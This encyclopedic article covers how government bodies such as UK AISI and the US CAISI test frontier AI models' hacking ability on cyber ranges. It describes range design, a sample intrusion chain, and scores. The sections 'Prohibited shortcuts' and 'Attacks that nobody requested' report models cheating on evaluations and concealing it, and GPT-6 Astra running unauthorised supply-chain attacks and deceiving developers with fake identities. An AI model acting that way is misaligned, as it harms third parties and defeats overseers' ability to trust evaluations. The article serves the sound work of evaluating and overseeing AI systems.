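# Government cyber ranges and national laboratories as test sites for frontier AI models

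## What a cyber range is and which public bodies test AI models

A cyber range is a closed network of real or virtual machines, built so that people can attack it without harming anyone. Governments, companies and universities use ranges to train security staff and test defences. Since 2024, some governments have also used them to measure how well a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) can break into a network on its own. They often do this before the developer releases the model. The work involves AI institutes in Britain and the United States, the model developers, the US Energy Department's laboratories, and defence and intelligence agencies. One argument for a government role is that only governments can build ranges realistic enough to produce useful results.

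A cyber range imitates an organisation's local network, including its systems, tools and applications, according to *Cyber Ranges*, a short guide from the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This network connects to a simulated internet with its own web pages, email and background traffic. Builders can use physical hardware, virtual machines or both. NIST wrote the guide with human trainees in mind. When the attacker is an AI model, testers tell it to break into one part of the range, called the target network.

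A language model by itself only produces text, so testers first turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a command line, that let it act over many steps without a person directing each one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes the agent's work as a cycle of observing, acting and updating. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it in an isolated environment and returns the output, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches its goal or uses up the amount of text the testers allow.

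### How a range differs from other tests

The easiest way to test what a model knows about hacking is to ask it questions. SecEval, a benchmark listed in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tests cybersecurity knowledge this way. A high score shows that the model knows the material, but not whether it can use that knowledge against a working computer.

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model must connect to a deliberately vulnerable server, then find and return a hidden string of text, the "flag". In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on his work at the British government's AI institute, Mahmoud Ghanem (2025) said that these puzzles are easy to grade, since testers only have to compare two strings, and that public ones come with a human baseline because many people have already tried them. The drawbacks he listed are mostly matters of habit, and a determined author could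 fix each of them. Players publish their solutions online. Many puzzles run only on Linux servers, although corporate networks are full of Windows machines. A puzzle rarely has more than a handful of machines, each of which can reach all the others, and very seldom includes the monitoring that a competent defender would use.

Live networks, which organisations use for their daily business, offer the most realism. Human testers regularly work on them with the owner's consent. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, describes two such exercises that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran at critical infrastructure organisations at their request. At one organisation, the testers took over several workstations, raised their privileges and moved to other systems without the security team noticing. At the other, the security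 team caught and isolated the first attempt. AI agents have also worked on live networks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) cites ARTEMIS, a system of several cooperating agents that outperformed nine of ten human participants on a university network of 8,000 machines.

A live network is a poor place to measure a frontier model because an agent that misjudges a command can interrupt real services or expose real people's data. Testers also cannot reset the network to its starting state and repeat the attack, so they cannot reliably compare two models or estimate how often one model succeeds. They can reset a range and repeat the attack, but its builders have to create the realism themselves. In Ghanem's view, something is a range and more than a large puzzle if it closely represents the systems the testers worry about, measures effects other than finding a hidden string, and has a layout complicated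 enough that an agent must explore, backtrack and reuse in one place what it has learned in another.

### An intrusion as a chain of steps

Suppose a small parts supplier has four machines: an office workstation, a file server, an administrator's workstation and a database server with customer records. A firewall lets the office workstation reach the file server and the administrator's workstation, but only the administrator's workstation can reach the database. An attacker who wants the customer records might proceed as follows.

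1. The attacker gains entry by sending an attachment that an employee opens on the office workstation.
2. From there the attacker surveys the network and finds the file server and the administrator's workstation. The database does not show up.
3. On the file server, an old backup script contains the administrator's password in plain text. The attacker copies it.
4. With the password, the attacker logs in to the administrator's workstation. Security specialists call this lateral movement, since the attacker moves sideways from one machine to another inside the network.
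5. The administrator's workstation can reach the database, so the attacker copies the records and sends them out of the network.

Although no single step here is hard, the intrusion is difficult because each step depends on the one before and nothing on the file server marks the backup script as the file that matters. A puzzle author could turn step 3 into a capture-the-flag challenge by handing over the file server and asking for the password. An agent that solved the challenge would have shown one of the skills the intrusion needs, but it would not have had to do the search.

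An agent that is reliable at each step of an intrusion can still often fail to complete the whole chain. If it starts on the office workstation and has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the four remaining steps, independently, it completes the intrusion with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Over 32 steps, the same reliability gives 0.9³², or about 3%. The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that the British institute uses, has 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a chain running from reconnaissance through credential theft and lateral movement to the removal of data from an internal database. The calculation is too pessimistic about real agents, which can retry a failed step or look for another route, but it explains why testers distrust scores on separate tasks. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) cites CAIBench, a collection of tests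 that includes range exercises, as evidence that performance on isolated tasks does not reliably predict end-to-end success.

Some ranges cover only part of the chain. According to Ghanem, the British ranges in early 2025 began after step 1, on the assumption that an attacker has many ways to get a first foothold and that the interesting question is what happens next. CISA's testers resorted to the same assumption at the organisation that had blocked them. A result from such a range therefore does not measure a model's skill at deceiving employees.

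### The model as attacker and the model as target

The range tests described so far are capability tests, which measure what a model can do to a target. A robustness test measures how well the model itself withstands attacks. The tester may look for a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, or may tamper with the data the model learns from.

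Some institutions test both a model's capabilities and its safeguards, but treat the two separately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities separately from the effectiveness of safeguards. The two results can also change independently, since a developer can make a model harder to misuse while the model becomes better at hacking. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* records that safeguards have improved, but also that AISI's testers found some way around them in every system they examined.

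A facility's official label is a poor guide to which of the two it does. Several government "AI testbeds" run only robustness tests. Executive Gov, a trade publication for US government contractors, reports that NIST launched a different kind of testbed programme in July 2026, to evaluate model performance on data that NIST keeps sequestered. Neither kind of testbed measures whether a model could get from the office workstation to the customer database.

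For capability tests, testers want the model before its public release, while their findings can still affect the decision to release it. The developer can then add protections, restrict who may use the model or postpone the launch, and defenders get some notice. After release, anyone with an account can try the same attack. The access window, the time between the testers receiving the model and the developer releasing it, is often short, which Ghanem gave as a reason his institute invested early in automated tests. Early access also has a drawback. The developer may keep changing the model, so a test of an early version can understate the released model's abilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that a later checkpoint (a saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a range that no model had completed before.

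Testers also ask for a reduced-safeguard version, one that refuses less or runs without the filters that developers use to catch misuse. If an ordinary version declines to attack the file server, the tester learns very little about its skill. British testers have found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, so testers cannot safely assume that a determined attacker will always meet a refusal. The score of a reduced-safeguard version is best read as an estimate of what such an attacker could obtain, and it overstates what an ordinary customer gets. US agencies now treat these versions as a hazard in themselves. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the agencies' guidance of 16 October 2026 is aimed particularly at "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards".

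### The public bodies and their names

The "SI" in that phrase stands for "super intelligence" and means AI. President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that changed the executive branch's term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the instruction to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order defines SI as the same technologies that the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence covers, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The federal term therefore differs from "superintelligence" in philosophy, which usually means a system far beyond human ability.

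Agencies do not have to rewrite older papers, so both sets of terms are still in use. NIST's general page on AI, online since 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. In their accounts of the October guidance, Executive Gov calls the White House's July 2025 plan the "AI Action Plan", while The Vanguard USA calls it the "SI Action Plan". Two of the bodies that test or secure AI models have also changed their names.

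The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a centre within NIST, is the US government's main point of contact for companies that want their models tested. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it took its current name in autumn 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its task is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

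The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, does classified work. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), its director determines which models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability. The NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center in 2026. When the centre was founded, the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* reported that it would develop evaluation methods and risk frameworks with industry and the national laboratories. Its stated purpose emphasises robustness. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines the centre's field as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing".

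CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps to defend federal networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water. Executive Gov's *From AI to 6G* (2026) reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, divides AI security into securing the models, using AI for defence, and making sure that organisations understand the governance and data risks, and that he wants the agency active in all three. None of these areas includes measuring what a model can do to a network, though CISA knows first-hand what real targets look like from its exercises on live networks.

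The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, most run by contractors. Besides energy, they work on nuclear weapons, computing and the security of the electricity grid. Ten, including Idaho, Sandia, Pacific Northwest, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore, were founding members of the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI chairs and that tests AI models for national security risks. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) also lists the NSA, CISA and the National Institutes of Health among the initial participants, and states that members are expected to contribute technical infrastructure as well as expertise.

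Britain concentrates this work in the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests models for dangerous capabilities and also tests their safeguards. For hacking, it uses 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also uses ranges to test whether a model can carry out a multi-step attack.

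## How the UK AI Security Institute tests models on ranges

UK AISI runs the best-documented government programme for testing models on ranges. The programme started with simpler tests. In 2023 most testers still graded models on written questions. Ghanem said AISI skipped most of that stage and commissioned its own capture-the-flag puzzles before adapting any public ones, because it thought it understood the risks it wanted to model better than the people who run puzzle competitions did.

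The puzzles gave little information about models that failed, because an agent that came within one command of the flag scored the same as one that never found a way in. AISI's staff began to divide tasks into checkpoints and to use automatic graders that read the log of each run and summarised where the agent got stuck. They also gave a model hints between its commands on a hard puzzle to find out how close it was to a solution. The puzzles still didn't resemble a company's network, so Ghanem's team decided to build such a network from scratch.

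The puzzles have also become too easy for the best models. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, an article on the institute's December 2025 trends report, says models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from under 10% two years earlier. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed such tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

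In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported success rates of nearly 100% for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the longest tasks in the collection. AISI had limited both models to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text, often words or parts of words) per task. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle reliably.

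### Building a range

AISI found that no existing range quite suited its needs. Some suited the AI systems of the early 2020s, which had different weaknesses from language models. Others were for training people and often restrict what trainees can do so that an exercise teaches a single vulnerability. Software can generate ranges automatically by combining weaknesses from a stock list, but it is poor at producing clues that connect one part of a network with another. Ghanem gave the example of a suspicious-looking PDF on one machine that reveals the layout of machines elsewhere. Someone has to plan such a clue with the whole network in view, and the people who can do this are mostly busy defending real networks.

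Puzzle authors usually package each server as a container, which starts quickly but shares the host computer's operating system. AISI considered adding firewalls to a network of containers but decided against it because it would still have been hard to run anything except Linux or install realistic monitoring. It chose physical servers with a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into many virtual ones. This lets AISI run Windows, install old and unpatched programs fairly safely, and arrange the network as it likes. One drawback is that a group of Windows security features did not work well on nested virtual machines, so the builders of AISI's newest range turned them off, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

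SpecterOps, a private American company, has helped build the ranges. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page advertising the company's services, quotes AISI thanking it for its expertise in "designing and building the cyber ranges" behind the institute's research on multi-step attacks. SpecterOps now also sells dozens of ready-made scenarios, so evaluators have more to choose from than Ghanem found in early 2025.

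### Three ranges

AISI has published more about The Last Ones than about any other range. It simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of a network). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. The builders planted the weaknesses and arranged them in a sequence, so a complete attack route is certain to exist. Nobody defends the network, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore treats completing the attack as evidence that a model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has access to them.

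Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Ghanem said testers on such a range might emulate part of an industrial controller to see whether the agent can affect it. An agent must first get through ordinary office systems. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck there, so its failure to finish was not evidence that it lacked skill with industrial equipment.

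Zero Energy is a harder corporate range, which AISI built over five months and revealed on 1 December 2026. It simulates a company doing commercially sensitive research. The corporate, management and research parts of the network each have a separate installation of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. The defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on the machines that looks for malicious activity. The builders did not plant a route through these defences. To succeed, an agent must recover the stored, scrambled form of the research network's main administrator's password.

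In his 2025 talk, Ghanem said that a model's ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing he would want to check. AISI does not yet fully test this. The Last Ones has no defensive tools, and Zero Energy has automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to suspicious activity.

### How a run goes

A run on The Last Ones begins after the attacker's initial entry. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains that the agent can reach the network but has no credentials, so it has to find weaknesses and steal passwords before it can move between machines. On Zero Energy, the agent works from a virtual machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools.

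AISI uses the prompt to set the agent's goal and limits. OpenAI has described runs from July 2026 in which AISI's prompt identified the networks that the agent could attack, listed several systems as out of scope, and told the agent to find a flag inside the range. AISI turned off the model's cyber classifiers, which filter misuse, and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that month in which some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI kept the internet off for its tests on Zero Energy.

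Each attempt at The Last Ones may use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit for a single task in the puzzle collection. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that such a run costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese. Ten attempts with Opus 4.6 would cost about $850 in tokens, which is small compared with the cost of spending months building the range.

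The token limit affects the score. Mythos Preview was still completing new steps as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have gone further with a larger token budget. An attacker with more money could pay for more tokens, so a score on The Last Ones underestimates what the strongest models could do on the same network.

AISI usually makes ten attempts with a model and records how many steps each attempt completes and how many attempts reach the end. Its chart of older results mixes different amounts of testing. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts at the full token limit. GPT-5.3-Codex and several earlier models had only five at that limit, so their averages are less certain. AISI stopped the two oldest models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 10 million tokens, so their averages come from a shorter test.

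### Results from April to December 2026

The table gives the main published scores. A dash marks a missing figure. Zero Energy has no planned sequence of steps to count, so its results show only whether a run succeeded. The figures for the two Chinese models come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test. The Zero Energy counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

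| Reported | Model | Range | Full completions | Average steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | AISI |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | AISI |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None | – | AISI |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – | AISI |
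| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | – | AISI |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | AISI |
| July 2026, updated August | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | – | 11 of 32 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| July 2026, updated August | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 17 of 32 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | Mathur |
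| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs | – | Mathur |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | – | Mathur |

The Decoder and Digital Watch, reporting on AISI's first evaluation of GPT-5.5, give two completions in ten attempts. AISI reported three in its May 2026 post and did not explain the change. The table uses three because it is AISI's later figure. The choice matters little, since a difference of one run in ten could easily be due to chance.

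Most of the gap in average steps between Mythos Preview and the older Opus 4.6 comes from the three runs in which Mythos Preview completed every step. Its ten runs in April add up to about 220 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of these, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16 across all its runs. Step counts also don't show why an agent stopped. AISI points out that the agent may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or may have been unable to keep a long plan going.

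No model solved The Last Ones until April 2026. By August, four publicly released closed models (whose developers keep the parameters private) had solved it. The best two solved it in six and seven of their ten attempts, and the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release for anyone to download, had also solved it once. With so many models near the end of the range, AISI needed a harder range to tell the strongest apart.

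AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on all twelve attempts. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told *The Guardian*. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run except one, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. AISI wrote that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

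Both Astra models succeeded every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cost less. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while a typical solution by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

An error in the range's router settings made the task easier than intended. AISI meant the agents to start outside the protected part of the network and compromise some external machines first. Instead, the agents could disguise their connections as internal ones and reach the protected services directly, though still without a password. The result is good evidence that the models could take over this network from inside it, but does not show that they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to fix the error and test the two starting positions separately.

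### Prohibited shortcuts

Agents can also cheat on tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the scope of the task or that the rules explicitly forbid. For example, an agent might search the internet for the solution or attack the computer that runs the test.

Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the analysis covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how much it cheats, and concluded that the way a developer trains a model matters a good deal.

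These rates are minimums. AISI used another language model to flag violations in the logs and checked it against examples that people had identified by hand, but the model may still have missed some. When asked, the agents did not reliably admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the forbidden action either.

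A successful shortcut inflates a score because the agent gets credit for a skill it did not use. On a range with ten attempts, a single undetected case raises the completion rate by ten percentage points. AISI's staff therefore read the transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and to the best of their knowledge no reported score includes a successful cheat. That assurance depends on their ability to spot cheating, which AISI expects to become harder as models improve. The checking already slows its work. In the worst case, a tester may have to discard a result. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

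The router fault in Zero Energy is a different problem, because the agents had permission to attack that network and the builders made the mistake. Reading the transcripts helps with both problems, since a tester who sees only that a run succeeded can't tell which route the agent took.

### Attacks that nobody requested

A range score measures how far an agent gets when testers tell it to attack. In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether a model would carry out a supply-chain attack without permission. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software to reach the people who use it. AISI gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra a security task in a simulated environment, with the cyber classifiers off.

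According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then tightened the instructions, limiting the task to a list of local systems, but complete attacks still occurred occasionally.

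Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The ambiguous reply may explain some of the attacks, but it is a weaker explanation for those that followed the clearer instructions.

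By contrast, OpenAI reports in the model's system card (the document that describes its testing and risks) that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes figures from OpenAI's own tests, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both findings could be correct, because a model may stay within its scope in one tester's scenarios but exceed it in another's. In that case, a developer's figure of 0% is a poor guide to situations the developer did not test. Socket also notes that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the outside findings, though the system card included them.

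AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its test. A model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently from one that believes its targets are real. It could become more careful because it suspects a test, or less careful because it thinks no one can be hurt, so the 29.2% could be too high or too low as an estimate of its behaviour outside the simulation. AISI judged from the transcripts and earlier incidents that the model might attempt the same thing on real systems. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attempts.

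### Ties to British intelligence, staff and money

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises British organisations on defending their networks. AISI consulted the NCSC when building its harder ranges, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, and NCSC staff helped review the security architecture of Zero Energy. Their review gives some outside support to AISI's description of Zero Energy as a hardened network. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said it may be more secure than many networks in daily use.

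The NCSC also bases advice on test results. After the December result, it told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to take old systems offline if they cannot patch or monitor them. Haigh warned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. The two bodies had already worked together on how defenders can use frontier models, and on adapting the usual methods for reporting software flaws to flaws in AI safeguards.

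It is unclear how much secret knowledge goes into the ranges. In an early account of its methods, AISI argued that state-backed evaluators have "unique capability and expertise" for bringing national security information into their tests. The published descriptions of Zero Energy mention consultation and a design review, but no classified data on attackers and no range that GCHQ operates itself. They are equally consistent with a close working relationship behind the scenes and with a commercial contractor and a few government experts doing all the important work.

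In May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers across all its subjects, including hacking (AISI, 2024). A year earlier, when its chair arrived in government, the responsible department employed one AI researcher. The £27 million that AISI announced in February 2026 is the total for the Alignment Project, not a testing budget. The project gives grants for research on making AI systems behave as intended, and AISI is one of its funders.

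The Prime Minister received AISI's Zero Energy findings before their publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. OpenAI told reporters that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model had been on the market for two weeks when the results became public, with stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested.

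## US testing agreements with AI developers since 2024

CAISI, the American counterpart of UK AISI, gets access to unreleased models through voluntary testing agreements. Each developer agrees to let a government body test its models, and the two sides set out in writing how they will work together. The first American agreements were memoranda of understanding, which Jackson (2024) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* as not legally binding.

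A licence would give the government much more power, because a company couldn't sell its product without one. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements as a way to share information and encourage "voluntary product improvements", and mentions no power to block a release. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that car safety works differently, because federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards.

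As the buyer in a procurement contract, the government can set conditions. According to NIST, CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. A developer whose model did badly in such an evaluation might lose a government customer but could still sell the model to everyone else.

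CAISI also formed a research partnership in March 2026 with OpenMined, a non-profit, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Such a partnership can improve CAISI's methods, but it doesn't oblige any developer to hand over an unreleased model.

### The first agreements and the TRAINS Taskforce

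On 29 August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks together, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with UK AISI. The announcement did not define a "major" model or give a minimum period of access before release.

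On 20 November 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring together some of the knowledge that other parts of the government hold about weapons, power grids and foreign hackers. The founding announcement lists the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, ten national laboratories, the NSA, CISA and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to a note that NIST added to its copy of the announcement.

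The taskforce's subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members are supposed to jointly develop new tests and assess risks, and to hold red-teaming exercises, in which experts play an adversary, but this does not commit any laboratory to hosting a frontier model.

### The Action Plan and the agreements of May 2026

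The Trump administration kept the testing role when it renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, but added an emphasis on competition with China. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish its evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI must also compare the capabilities of American and rival systems, track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for security flaws and malign foreign influence in rivals' models.

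On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Action Plan and instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Press accounts differ on which deals were renegotiated. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* says they were the deals with the three new companies, while MeriTalk says they were the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's wording, "previously announced partnerships", fits MeriTalk's account better.

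The new agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and other research. They allow testing in classified settings. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the arrangement and stressed that it was voluntary.

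NIST said in the same announcement that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. It did not name the models or say how many of the evaluations concerned hacking. The total may also include tests of models already on the market, and it does not show how thoroughly CAISI tested any one model.

### Published results on hacking

Five CAISI publications since September 2025 include hacking results. Each covers one or more Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. These comparisons are useful evidence of what the agreements provide. For the *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of the public versions' safeguards switched off.

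CAISI's first comparison, in September 2025, covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In robustness tests, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them.

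CAISI initially measured hacking ability with Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag puzzles, and CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. NIST's page on CAISI's later evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking gives Cybench scores for seven models, ranging from 16.7% to 73.5%.

CAISI has since moved to harder tests. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult puzzles from an Arizona State University training platform. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 achievements, from reproducing a crash to running any code it chooses.

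The following scores come from the GLM-5.2 assessment, dated July 2026. They are the percentage of puzzles solved on CTF-Archive-Diamond and the percentage of available achievements earned on ExploitBench.

| Model | CTF-Archive-Diamond | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5 | 40.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6 | 57.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4 | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32 (estimated) | – |

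GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the puzzles, but the difference could be due to chance. Mythos Preview has a clear lead of more than 16 points on ExploitBench. Which model is best therefore depends partly on which hacking skill is tested.

The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a method that CAISI borrowed from school examinations, item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

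pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of completing it. After fitting the ability and difficulty values to the available results, CAISI can estimate how a model would have done on tasks it never attempted. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. Across all subjects, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance.

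The method can compare models that were given different tests, but it reduces each model's ability to a single number. That number doesn't show, for example, that one model is better at puzzles and another at writing exploits. CAISI's estimate of the overall hacking ability of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, is less certain because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

Another weakness of the puzzle scores is that some models may have been trained on the answers, since players often publish solutions to such puzzles. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI listed two of its nine benchmarks as held-out and uncontaminated, meaning that the tasks should not have been in the models' training data, but the hacking benchmark was not one of them.

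### Whether CAISI has used a range

Of the five publications, only the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI reports a test on a cyber range. The test used UK AISI's range, The Last Ones, and the two institutes did not say which of them ran the test.

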